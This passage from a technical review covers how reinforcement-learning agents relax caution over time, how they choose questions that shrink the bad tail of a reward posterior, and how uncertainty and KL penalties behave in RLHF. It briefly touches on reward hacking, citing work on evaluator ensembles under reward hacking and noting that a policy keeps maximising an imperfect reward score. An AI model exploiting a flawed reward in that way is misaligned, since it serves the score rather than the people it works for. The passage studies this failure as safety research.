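The loss per step therefore tends to zero. The middle term is the loss from early caution, and setting δ = 1/√(SA) reduces it to the size of the first term. A second bound compares the agent with the best policy at level q_min, with both policies valued at that level. It also grows as √T and has no δ term.

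The experiments used q_min = 0.2 and a δ of 5 or 10, although 1/√(SA) lies between 0.125 and 0.29 in these tasks. In RiverSwim, the agent starts at one end of a chain of 6 or 10 states, with a reward of 0.005 there and a larger one at the far end. On the shorter chain, an agent with q fixed at 0.1 stayed near the start, while one at 0.5 reached the far end more often. On the longer chain, agents at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew almost linearly. An agent at 0.5, the median, is close to neutral, so removing caution was not enough to move the agent away from the start of the longer chain. The scheduled agent had lower regret on both chains than posterior sampling, a standard method that draws one model from the posterior and acts optimally for it. The scheduled agent probably got further than the fixed agents because it became optimistic.

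The other main test added a shortcut to the slippery Frozen Lake grid. The shortcut drops the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, and the holes are hard to leave. Here the scheduled agent and all three fixed levels had lower regret than posterior sampling. A fixed level of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3. On an ordinary version of the grid, changing δ from 5 to 15 lowered the schedule's final regret by only 3%.

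Well-tried actions stayed at q = 0.2 in these runs, so only the narrowing posterior relaxed the caution about them. At δ = 10, an action with an average number of visits leaves q_min only after about 17,000 pseudo-episodes, and the runs lasted about 450 or 900. The schedule raised q for rarely tried actions. On the ten-state chain, an action that the agent has never tried is still at q_min after 100 steps, reaches the median after about 300, and is near the 0.9 quantile after 1,000. Its q rises because the agent has been taking other actions, even though it has learned nothing about this one.

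Visit counts are also a poor guide when people have to supply the reward, because an agent can take an action a thousand times without anyone labelling the result. A version for learned rewards would have to count labels or, better, measure how much they narrowed the posterior for that action.

### Measured uncertainty

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, choose q afresh at every step according to how unfamiliar the current state is. They measure this with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's outputs on the states the agent visits. The prediction error u is small for familiar states and large for new ones. After dividing u by its running average, the method (ARA) sets:

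q = exp(−u)

A fully familiar state gives q near 1, a state of average novelty gives 0.37, and a state three times as novel as average gives 0.05. The agent then applies CVaR at that q to its learned return distribution. This relaxation is local and reversible, since the agent becomes cautious again when it reaches an unfamiliar state.

In simulated walking tasks where friction and body mass changed by up to 20% between episodes, ARA's final return on a four-legged robot was at least 14% higher than the returns of a risk-neutral agent and agents with q fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. On a one-legged hopper, ARA only matched the best fixed-q agent (q = 0.75), though it reached that performance three times as fast as the risk-neutral agent. Schubert and colleagues also report that ARA had up to seven times fewer failures than fixed-q agents in risk-sensitive tasks.

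Their argument that no fixed level suits all conditions is weaker than these results. They trained an agent to cross a windy grid with lava, then changed the wind and tested about ten fixed levels for 100 episodes each. The best level was 0.1 under one new wind direction and 0.9 under another. Failure rates ranged from 22% to 33% in one case and from 34% to 49% in the other, but ten identical policies, each tested for 100 independent episodes, would show ranges of about 14 and 15 points by chance alone.

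ARA treats novelty as a sign of danger because the reward function penalises failures, so a trained agent seldom visits states near them. This assumes the reward function already penalises the right things. If the reward is unknown, an agent can become very familiar with a state that people would condemn, and ARA would then set q close to 1 there.

DRL-ORA, the method of Wu, Li and colleagues, measures uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble. Each member estimates the value of an action, and X_t is the distribution of those estimates at step t. For every candidate level, the method records how much the cautious estimate changed after an update:

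loss_t(q) = | CVaR_q(X_t) − CVaR_q(X_{t+1}) |

It then picks the q between 0.1 and 1 that minimises the sum of past losses minus σ·q, where σ is a small positive random number. This favours the level at which the cautious estimate has been most stable. The method provably does almost as well as the best fixed level in hindsight, with regret that grows as √T, but this regret measures instability, not lost reward or harm.

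Stability is a questionable goal for a safety setting. If the members disagree strongly but their estimates have stopped changing, the loss is zero at every level, so the σ·q term alone determines the choice and favours q = 1. The result is the same if the ensemble's members share the same error from the start.

In a simulated drone task with obstacles, DRL-ORA reached the target more often than every earlier method it was compared with. It also crashed more often than two of them: an agent with q fixed at 1, and TOP, which chooses among preset levels based on recent changes in reward. It crashed less often than an agent with q = 0.5, except when there were few obstacles. The table gives success and collision rates in percent over 500 test flights.

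| Method | Few obstacles | More obstacles | Most obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed q = 1 | 88 / 4 | 74 / 10 | 52 / 25 |
| TOP | 90 / 1 | 78 / 5 | 60 / 26 |
| DRL-ORA | 92 / 6 | 81 / 13 | 64 / 28 |

With few or moderately many obstacles, the increase in crashes relative to TOP is too large to attribute to chance, but the gains in success are small enough that they could be due to chance. The drone's score rewards success and subtracts points for collisions, so a designer who weighted crashes more heavily could prefer TOP.

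DRL-ORA's risk levels also departed from the usual progression from caution to boldness. In the drone task and a packing problem, it started close to risk-neutral and became more cautious when the ensemble's spread grew. On CartPole, it stayed fairly bold throughout.

Song and colleagues also have an uncertainty-driven variant for continuous states, where visit counts make no sense. It replaces the count with the inverse of the posterior standard deviation and caps q at 0.95. More uncertain actions get a higher q, to encourage exploration. ARA takes similar inputs but lowers q in less familiar states, to avoid uncertainty.

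### Measured performance

A schedule can also adjust a penalty according to how wrong the agent's estimates are. In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) subtract β times the average disagreement between several value estimates from the predicted value. With two estimates and β = 0.5, this equals taking the minimum. They assume that the algorithm's current value estimates for stored actions are right on average. The algorithm raises β when its training targets for those actions (the observed reward plus the penalised value predicted for what follows) run higher than the estimates, and lowers β when they run lower. Cetin and Celiktutan found that the bias in predicted values varied between tasks, stages of training and random seeds, so no fixed β could have removed it. On a simulated humanoid, the method reached a score of 5,000 more than nine times faster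 than the algorithm it extends. An optional addition, pessimism annealing, starts with deliberately optimistic estimates to encourage exploration and removes the optimism later.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies that range from bold to cautious instead of fixing one penalty coefficient. A selection algorithm chooses among them in each state based on observed rewards. In the motivating experiment, the most cautious policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the boldest did best after the dynamics and rewards had changed. A rule like ARA assumes the opposite, though the aim here was fast adaptation and a bad trial only lowered simulated reward.

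These methods need the true reward to measure the agent's performance. If the agent uses a learned reward function instead, behaviour that the function overrates looks good, and the schedule may lower the penalty when it should raise it. Fresh human labels could replace the true reward, but then the schedule can adapt only as fast as people provide them.

### How the horizon favours caution or optimism

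*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies when an agent should move from caution to optimism in a simple setting. The agent repeatedly chooses among K options and sees a noisy reward each time. It starts with m observations collected by an earlier policy, m_i of them for option i. A cautious agent picks the option whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound, and an optimistic agent picks the one with the highest upper bound.

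If the agent will act only once, optimism can be a bad choice. It may pick the option with the fewest observations, with no later round in which to use what it learns. Over many rounds, the cautious agent can get stuck on a mediocre option because it never tests the others. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case loss relative to the earlier policy after T rounds is at most:

- T · Σ√m_i / m for the cautious agent;
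- √(KT) for the optimistic agent, once T is at least about m.

The break-even point, where the two bounds are equal, is T = m if the past observations are spread evenly across the options and T = K·m if they all concern one option. With 10 options and 1,000 observations, it therefore lies between about 1,000 and 10,000 rounds.

The algorithm that Sentenac and colleagues propose decides when to explore based on a budget rather than elapsed time. Each round, it computes the budget by comparing a conservative estimate of what its optimistic choices have earned with a benchmark slightly below what the cautious choice guarantees. It plays optimistically if the budget is positive and cautiously otherwise. A parameter a controls the size of the budget, with a = 0 giving the purely cautious agent and a large a giving nearly the optimistic one. When the horizon is known, the loss relative to the earlier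 policy after t rounds is at most t·(1 + a)·b with high probability, where b measures how uncertain the earlier policy's value is. This guarantee comes with an extra loss relative to the best option, which grows in proportion to 1/(a·b).

The budget counts cautious rounds that the agent could still play before the end. An agent that knows its horizon is long can therefore explore from the start, so even here theory does not always support starting cautiously. If the horizon is unknown, the algorithm assumes a horizon of 2 rounds and doubles it each time those rounds run out, which limits early exploration.

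### The case for and against a schedule

A designer who sets the risk level at q = 0.05 because mistakes would be serious has no reason to raise q when labels arrive. The labels make a mistake less likely but no less serious, and the penalty c(q)·s already falls as s shrinks. Raising q in response to the same labels counts the evidence twice.

In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 1.0 and an uncertain action, suppose the uncertain action has a posterior mean of 1.25. The agent values it by a posterior quantile and receives one label per pseudo-episode. With q fixed at 0.05, the agent switches to the uncertain action after 43 labels, when the probability that this action is worse than the safe one has fallen to about 5%. (CVaR at the same q is stricter and requires 68 labels.) Under the adaptive schedule with δ = r = 1, the agent switches after 17 labels, when that probability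 is still about 14%. It switches 26 labels sooner, but at almost three times the risk. If the posterior mean is 1.5, the fixed and adaptive agents both switch after 10 labels.

The main argument for schedules is that lasting caution can block learning. Song and colleagues prove this with an example in which a safe action gives a steady reward but reveals nothing. By giving up one step's reward, the agent could take another action that would reveal which of two possible worlds it is in. An agent that looks only at the lower tail never takes that action, so its posterior never changes and it makes the same decision forever. In their second example, the untried action is an irreversible gamble, and caution is valuable.

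The table uses the same numbers for both examples: a discount factor of 0.9, a safe reward of 0.3 per step, and a 70% probability of the good world. The gamble leads to +1 per step forever in the good world and −1 in the bad one. The figures for the probe apply to an agent that acts on what it learns.

| Option | Good world | Bad world | Mean | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
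| Probe | 8.1 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Gamble | 9.0 | −9.0 | 3.6 | −9.0 |

With q fixed at 0.2, the agent refuses both the probe and the gamble, but under the adaptive schedule it eventually accepts both. While the agent plays safe, its posterior stays the same, but the level for each untried action rises. Once that level passes 0.3, the quantile jumps from the bad world to the good one. The agent avoids the first trap but falls into the second, because neither elapsed time nor a visit count reflects whether a trial is reversible.

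BROIL's fixed mixture of mean and CVaR can distinguish the probe from the gamble. At q = 0.2, it accepts the probe for any λ above 0.08 but the gamble only for λ above 0.95. This requires a planner that accounts for what it will learn from the probe, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. But it shows that the trap comes partly from planning as if the agent will learn nothing more, and loosening q is a crude fix for that.

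The second argument for schedules is that caution reduces reward. When labels keep arriving, this loss shrinks as 1/√n even without a schedule. When none arrive, the agent has no evidence that its caution is unnecessary. On the slippery grid, a fixed q of 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3, which suggests choosing a milder q at the outset rather than raising q over time.

Some changes in the stakes justify changing q. If people gain the ability to undo the agent's actions, mistakes do less harm and a higher q makes sense. If the agent starts making many more decisions, q may need to fall, because a 5% chance of overestimating each action produces more mistakes when there are more actions. Sentenac and colleagues account for this when the horizon is unknown by shrinking the permitted error probability as 1/t², so a starting value of 0.05 falls to 0.000005 by round 100. The confidence intervals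 still narrow for options the agent keeps trying, because the stricter level widens them only slowly.

### Schedules for an unknown reward

No published schedule appears to change q, λ or a penalty coefficient in response to a reward posterior learned from human feedback. The adaptive quantile schedule assumes a known reward, and the other methods described here learn from rewards that the agent observes or that a dataset records. The closest starting point is the continuous-state variant of the quantile schedule, because it takes a posterior standard deviation as input, and a reward posterior also has one. However, using this variant unchanged would make the agent favour the actions whose reward it is least certain about.

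That kind of optimism works in ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent observes when an action earns less than expected. With a learned reward, trying an action teaches the agent nothing about its reward unless a person evaluates the result. Suppose an uncertain action has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. At q = 0.76, the level in the table for k = 1,000, the agent values it at 1.2 and prefers it to a safe action worth 1.0, even though the uncertain action has a 69% chance of being worse. If someone labels the outcome, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the agent can soon correct itself. Without a label, the agent keeps choosing the action, and a rising schedule further increases the value it assigns to that action.

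A reward ensemble has the same problem, because an optimistic rule favours responses that only a few members overrate. Capping q at 0.5 in a quantile schedule, or using CVaR, prevents this optimism in the agent's actions. Optimism is much safer for choosing which behaviours to show people in recordings or simulations, where a wrong guess wastes only one question.

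## Choosing questions that shrink the bad tail

People have limited time to answer questions, so how quickly an agent can become less cautious depends on what it asks. In active learning, where a learner picks its own questions, a common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain. An agent that follows this rule can learn a lot about the reward function and still be as cautious as before.

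### Why the most informative question may not help

The expected information gain of a question about the reward function R is:

gain = H(answer) − E_R[ H(answer | R) ]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about an outcome in bits; a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first term is large when the learner cannot predict the answer. People's answers are noisy, so some unpredictability would remain even if the learner knew R, and the second term subtracts it.

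Suppose a shortcut is worth 1.4, 1.6 or −3 under three hypotheses about the reward, with posterior probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A safe route is worth 1.0 under all three. The shortcut's mean value is 1.05, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. At q = 0.10, the tail contains only the −3 hypothesis, so the shortcut's CVaR is −3 and a cautious agent takes the safe route.

The agent can ask one of two questions. A detail question reveals whether the shortcut is worth 1.4 or 1.6, but if it is worth −3, the person answers at random. A danger question reveals whether the shortcut is worth −3.

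| Question | Information gain | Answer | Probability | Shortcut's CVaR afterwards | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.90 bits | Points to 1.4 | 0.50 | −3 | Safe route |
| Detail | 0.90 bits | Points to 1.6 | 0.50 | −3 | Safe route |
| Danger | 0.47 bits | Reassuring | 0.90 | 1.4 | Shortcut |
| Danger | 0.47 bits | Worrying | 0.10 | −3 | Safe route |

The detail question provides almost twice as much information, but neither answer changes the tail. Both answers are equally likely under the −3 hypothesis, so its probability stays at 0.10. The danger question has a 90% chance of ruling out the −3 hypothesis, which would let the agent take the shortcut. Even a risk-neutral agent should prefer the danger question, because it raises expected return by 0.40, compared with 0.02 for the detail question. Information gain measures how well a question separates hypotheses, whether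 or not the difference affects a decision.

The danger question is a tail query, one chosen because its answer would change the bad tail of the posterior. A tail query may need repeating. If people answer the danger question correctly only 90% of the time, one reassuring answer reduces the probability of the −3 hypothesis to 1.2%. The shortcut's CVaR is then 0.86, still below the value of the safe route. A second reassuring answer raises the CVaR to 1.34.

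### ActiveVaR

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use tail queries to teach a robot from demonstrations. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Draw a set of reward functions from the reward posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo.
2. Take the most probable reward function and compute the policy π that is optimal for it.
3. For every state s and every sampled reward function R, compute the policy loss. This is the return that the best policy for R would earn from s, minus the return that π would earn from s under R.
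4. For each state, sort the losses and read off their value at risk, usually at q = 0.05.
5. Ask a person about the state with the highest value at risk and add the answer to the data.
6. Update the posterior and the policy. Stop if the highest value at risk is now below a threshold ε, and otherwise return to step 3.

The question can take two forms. In an action query, the person says what the robot should do in the chosen state. In a critique query, the robot shows what its current policy would do from that state, and the person marks the desirable and undesirable parts of the run. The threshold can also be a percentage. If the value at risk is 5% of the optimal return, the robot can be highly confident that its policy earns within 5% of the best achievable return, provided its model of the task and the demonstrator is right.

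Choosing questions by policy loss directs them to uncertainty that could change a decision. In one of the paper's examples, a small gridworld has coloured cells of unknown value. After one demonstration, ActiveVaR and an earlier method that asks where the best action is least certain both choose the same first question. The earlier method's second question is about another state beside a blue cell. But the robot cannot avoid blue from any state on that side of the grid, so the value of blue makes no difference to what it should do there. ActiveVaR instead asks about a state beside a yellow cell.

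ActiveVaR has two weaknesses as a way of managing caution. First, it uses value at risk instead of CVaR, so it can stop too early. If the −3 hypothesis in the shortcut example had a probability of 0.04, the value at risk of the loss at q = 0.05 would be zero and the robot would stop asking questions, even though the CVaR of the loss would be 3.2. Second, the robot's policy is never cautious, because it is optimal for the most probable reward function. All the caution is in the stopping rule, so it disappears as soon as the risk falls below ε.

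In experiments, ActiveVaR had a clear advantage over random questions mainly when informative states were rare. Brown and colleagues first tested it in gridworlds of 64 squares with 48 features. With action queries, ActiveVaR reduced the average policy loss faster than random questions and the earlier uncertainty-based method did. With critique queries, its advantage over random questions was small, probably because almost any question was informative with so many features. ARC, a method that maximises information gain, learned more per critique than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

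They then made rewards and features sparse, and the advantage over random questions grew much larger. In a similar environment, they measured the worst loss from any starting state, which is closer to what ActiveVaR is designed to reduce. Random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring that loss below 0.01.

In another test, a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. It generated 50 random table layouts and asked for a demonstration on the one with the highest value at risk. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller placement errors than asking about random layouts. The value at risk also stayed above the actual worst error and moved closer to it as demonstrations arrived, which a stopping rule needs. But the demonstrations were synthetic, and the reward function that generated them was of the kind the robot assumed.

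### Asking about regret or about the whole posterior

Regret-based elicitation also selects questions that matter to decisions, but it doesn't use probabilities. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) keep an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. A policy's maximum regret is the most it could lose, relative to the best policy, under any reward function within the bounds. The agent follows the policy with the smallest maximum regret and asks questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is halfway between the bounds.

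In the shortcut example, suppose the agent knows only that the shortcut is worth between −3 and 1.6. Its maximum regret is 4 if it takes the shortcut and 0.6 if it takes the safe route. Three yes answers raise the lower bound to −0.7, then 0.45, then 1.025. The agent now knows that the shortcut is better than the safe route, but not whether it is worth 1.4 or 1.6.

To decide which reward to ask about, the method multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by how often a policy would collect that reward. It does this for two policies, the one the agent has chosen and the one that could outperform it by the most, and asks about the reward with the largest product. Regan and Boutilier compared this regret-based rule with one that always asks about the widest gap, on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The regret-based rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100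 questions on average, while 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained. The widest-gap rule reduced the remaining uncertainty to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

They also tested maximin, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case return. In a task of allocating computing resources between two servers, with 900 state–action pairs, the regret-based method asked questions about 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% for the maximin method. In both sets of problems, the regret-based questions mostly led to better policies, even when policies were judged by worst-case return. A low worst-case return may come from a reward that no policy can avoid, and learning more about that reward does not help the agent choose between policies.

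The method's main drawback is that it treats every answer as correct. One wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward, whereas a Bayesian learner can recover from the error. People may also struggle to say whether a reward exceeds a given number, though Regan and Boutilier suggest instead asking them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) chooses questions by information gain, the criterion that fails in the shortcut example. A person picks from a small set of reward functions according to how well each would make the agent behave in a training environment. In the paper's example, Alice wants an assistant to buy flights. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight from the training options, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one.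 The algorithm can offer her two reward functions, one that leads to a cheap overnight flight and one that leads to a more expensive daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

With a million candidate reward functions and 20 questions, choosing questions by information gain led to much lower regret in new environments than choosing them at random. The gap grew as learning went on, probably because a random question is unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remains. Choosing by information gain also removes the bad tail if the agent can ask enough questions to identify the reward function almost completely, but an agent that can ask only a few may ask about the danger too late.

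| | ActiveVaR | Regret-based elicitation | Active inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of knowledge | Samples from a posterior | Bounds on each reward | Posterior over a finite set |
| What the person does | Gives an action or critiques a run | Compares a reward with a number | Picks one of several reward functions |
| Which question it asks | Highest value at risk of policy loss | Widest gap, weighted by visits | Highest expected information gain |
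| When it stops | Value at risk below ε | Maximum regret low enough | After a set number of questions |

### A loop that relaxes caution through questions

An agent can combine tail queries with a cautious planner such as BROIL in one loop:

1. Fit the reward posterior to the feedback received so far.
2. Find the best cautious policy at a fixed q, and the policy that is best on average.
3. If the two differ, find the reward functions in the bad tail of the average-best policy. These are the binding hypotheses, because they are the reason the agent rejects that policy.
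4. Ask the question whose answer is likely to improve the cautious value most.
5. Update the posterior and optimise again.
6. Stop asking when no question is worth the person's time.

An agent that looked only at the tail of its cautious policy would not learn what to ask. In the shortcut example, the cautious policy takes the safe route, which is worth 1.0 under every hypothesis, so the agent would see no reason to ask anything. The useful question is about the shortcut, which the agent has rejected. ActiveVaR avoids this problem by evaluating a policy that is not cautious, and regret-based elicitation does so by considering the policy that would outperform the agent's own by the most.

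For step 4, the agent can compute how much each question would raise the cautious value of its best policy:

value of asking = E_answer[ best cautious value after the answer ] − best cautious value now

This is 0.36 for the danger question and zero for the detail question. It cannot be negative, because CVaR is a maximum over σ of an average, and an average of maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the average. A single answer can still make the agent more cautious, and if the agent's model is wrong, the true average effect can be harmful.

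The exact calculation is slow. With 50 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, the agent has to solve 100 planning problems before it asks anything. BROIL took two minutes to solve one on a grid of 3,600 states, and at that rate all 100 would take more than three hours. A faster approach is to consider only questions for which the binding hypotheses predict a different answer than the rest of the posterior does.

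Liampas (2023) built most of this loop in simulation in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a small single-author project. The agent moves through 12-by-12 gridworlds and plans either for the worst of several sampled rewards in each state or for the mean minus a variance penalty. It asks questions like those of Mindermann and colleagues, updates its posterior and plans again. When new features appeared in later environments, and while uncertainty was still high, the returns of the cautious agent's plans varied about half as much across the posterior as those of a risk-neutral agent's plans.

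Caution led to high loss early on because the agent often stayed near its starting point. The loss then fell abruptly, just as a risk-neutral planner with the same posterior became optimal. By that point the agent had learned almost the whole reward function. Liampas chose questions by information gain and did not test questions aimed at shrinking the bad tail, which might have lowered the loss sooner.

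### Evidence from language models

A language model's reward ensemble has to show where its predictions are likely to be wrong before disagreement can guide questions. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an ensemble from one language model with 417 million parameters and let it choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each from 16 random candidates. They tried three selection rules:

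- choose the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50;
- pick an ensemble member at random and choose the comparison it scores highest;
- choose the comparison on which the members' predictions vary most.

Over five runs, none of these rules did significantly better than random selection. The 50–50 rule is probably less effective because many of the questions it selects are also hard for people to judge, so their answers are noisy.

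To see why disagreement did not help, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its error. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model. An uncertainty penalty uses the same disagreement, so it would often miss the errors too.

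The result comes from one fairly narrow task, and the ensemble could choose only among existing comparisons. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where the reward models did not start from a shared pretrained model, choosing comparisons by disagreement helped in about three-quarters of tasks.

Two studies from 2026 found much the same with newer models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The rule did not consistently beat random pairs, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each round took about 20 times as long.

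Selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Training it on random pairs to avoid harmful answers lowered its average score on general ability tests by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the score hardly changed. Oh et al. tested only this selection rule and only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of answers, with a language model as the judge. The table shows how much each method improved on the base model. The paper treats differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for fine-tuned models as significant.

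| How it chooses pairs | Reward model accuracy | Average score of fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Highest uncertainty | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random for the reward model and clearly worse for fine-tuning. DeltaUCB picks the pair for which one answer could plausibly be much better than the other. Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB, or by a similar method based on random draws from the posterior, led to better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs. Pairs with a large quality gap probably make good training examples because the judge's verdict is clear and the model has an obvious difference to learn from. This is little evidence of whether they would remove a dangerous hypothesis.

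*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a theoretical argument against asking where uncertainty is greatest. If the goal is to predict which of two answers people prefer, the learner should ask about pairs whose confidence interval for the difference in reward contains zero. When the interval lies entirely above zero, the preference is already clear, however wide the interval is. On real preference data, the paper's methods needed fewer labels than existing active methods.

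This rule is close to a tail query because it targets uncertainty that could change a decision, but it doesn't account for the size of the possible loss. The intervals from −0.1 to 0.2 and from −3 to 1 both contain zero, but a mistake loses at most 0.2 in the first case and up to 3 in the second, so a cautious agent should usually ask about the second.

None of these language model experiments tests tail queries directly. They measure average accuracy, win rates or benchmark scores, which a rare but serious error barely changes. Similarly, random questions did nearly as well as ActiveVaR on average loss in one test but much worse on worst-case loss in another. The language model results do show that the uncertainty estimate has to be good. Hahami and colleagues make the same point about penalties, which help only if the variance reflects gaps in what the reward model has learned.

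A better estimate of uncertainty can make targeted questions worthwhile. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 6,800 human comparisons and sent the cases it was uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and slower model. Their uncertainty measure is high when a pair of answers is unlike the training data, and it excludes uncertainty that arises because the two answers are equally good. They compared this method with sending the same number of randomly chosen cases to DeepSeek-R1.

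| Test | Share sent to judge | Reward model alone | Random cases | Uncertain cases | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 24.1% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench accuracy | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended questions, the trained model's win rate was 29.8% when the system sent uncertain cases to the judge and 28.5% when it sent random ones. Just under a fifth of cases went to the judge in each condition.

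Routing is an easier problem than active learning because the judge's answer immediately replaces a doubtful score, which helps even if the reward model learns nothing about other cases. In this system the reward model never learns from the judge's answers, so its uncertainty does not shrink. A cautious agent would become bolder only in the cases the judge has settled. The judge can also be wrong, in which case routing replaces a doubtful score with a wrong one that is treated as certain.

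### How chosen questions can mislead a learner with a wrong model

An agent uses its model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers, so if the model is wrong, it may never ask the questions that would reveal the error. Suppose an agent can choose a setting x between 0 and 1 and assumes that the reward is w·x, with w unknown. The prior for w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise in people's ratings also has standard deviation 1. The true reward is 4x² − 3x, which is 1 at x = 1 but −0.5 at x = 0.5. The agent has to determine whether x = 0.5 is better than doing nothing, which has a reward of 0.

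Under the agent's model, a rating at setting x gives information about w in proportion to x², so asking about x = 1 seems the best way to learn about x = 0.5. After 100 such ratings, the posterior mean for x = 0.5 is typically about 0.50 and its CVaR at q = 0.05 is 0.39. The agent chooses x = 0.5 and receives −0.5. Both information gain and tail queries lead to this mistake, and more questions would only make the agent more confident.

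Asking about 100 random settings would have helped in two ways. The estimate of w would have been close to 0, so the agent would have had little reason to act. The ratings would also have shown a curve that the model cannot produce, departing from a straight line by about 4.5 standard errors.

Mindermann and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. When the true reward depended on products of features but the learner assumed a weighted sum, its posterior became narrow while its regret in new environments stayed high. The learner did well once it could consider the right kind of reward function, even though the reward functions in the questions were still weighted sums, so the problem was its hypotheses rather than the form of the questions. Zhao and Jun's guarantees likewise assume that the true reward function is among those the learner considers.

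When the reward model is a neural network, methods for choosing questions often replace it with a simpler approximation around its current estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, notes that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are.

A wrong model of how people answer can be just as harmful. In the shortcut example, the agent assumes people get the danger question wrong 10% of the time, so it takes the shortcut once reassuring answers outnumber worrying ones by two. Suppose people actually get it wrong 40% of the time, perhaps because the situation is unfamiliar. After two reassuring answers, the agent calculates a CVaR of 1.34, but the correct figure is −0.67.

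Continuing to ask makes this worse. If the shortcut really is worth −3, the chance that the first two answers are both reassuring is 16%. But if the agent keeps asking different people until reassuring answers outnumber the others by two, there is a 44% chance that it will eventually reach that lead, stop asking and take the shortcut. If people really erred only 10% of the time, that chance would be about 1%. Tail queries are especially prone to this problem because they tend to concern rare situations, which people may find hard to judge. The survey describes methods that choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, which could reduce the error rate if the learner knows who the experts are.

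Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement similarly misses errors that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal such errors. The learner needs outside evidence, such as human labels on cases where the members agree.

Random questions can provide that evidence, because the learner's model doesn't influence which cases they cover. A learner could ask mostly tail queries and some random ones. In the language model experiments, random selection worked about as well as choosing by uncertainty, which suggests that the learner would lose little by doing this. But a modest random sample will seldom include a rare and dangerous case, so it is better at exposing a model that is wrong in ordinary situations than one that is wrong only in the tail.

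## Repeated rounds of feedback in language model training

Developers adapt language models to human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model (the policy) so that its responses score higher. Two penalties can make this process cautious. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. An uncertainty penalty lowers the scores of responses on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. More feedback shrinks the uncertainty penalty for responses similar to the ones people have judged, but the KL penalty stays the same unless someone changes it.

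### How each penalty responds to more data

Standard RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, and β is the KL coefficient. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. The best policy has a simple form:

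π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If one response scores 0.5 higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(0.5/β), which is about 12 at β = 0.2 and 148 at β = 0.1. This factor doesn't depend on the amount of feedback behind the scores, so two reward models that give the same scores lead to the same policy, even if one learned from a thousand comparisons and the other from a million.

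The KL penalty also doesn't correct a wrong reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the policy still maximises the same imperfect score, only within a smaller region. Some recent large-scale training for reasoning drops the penalty.

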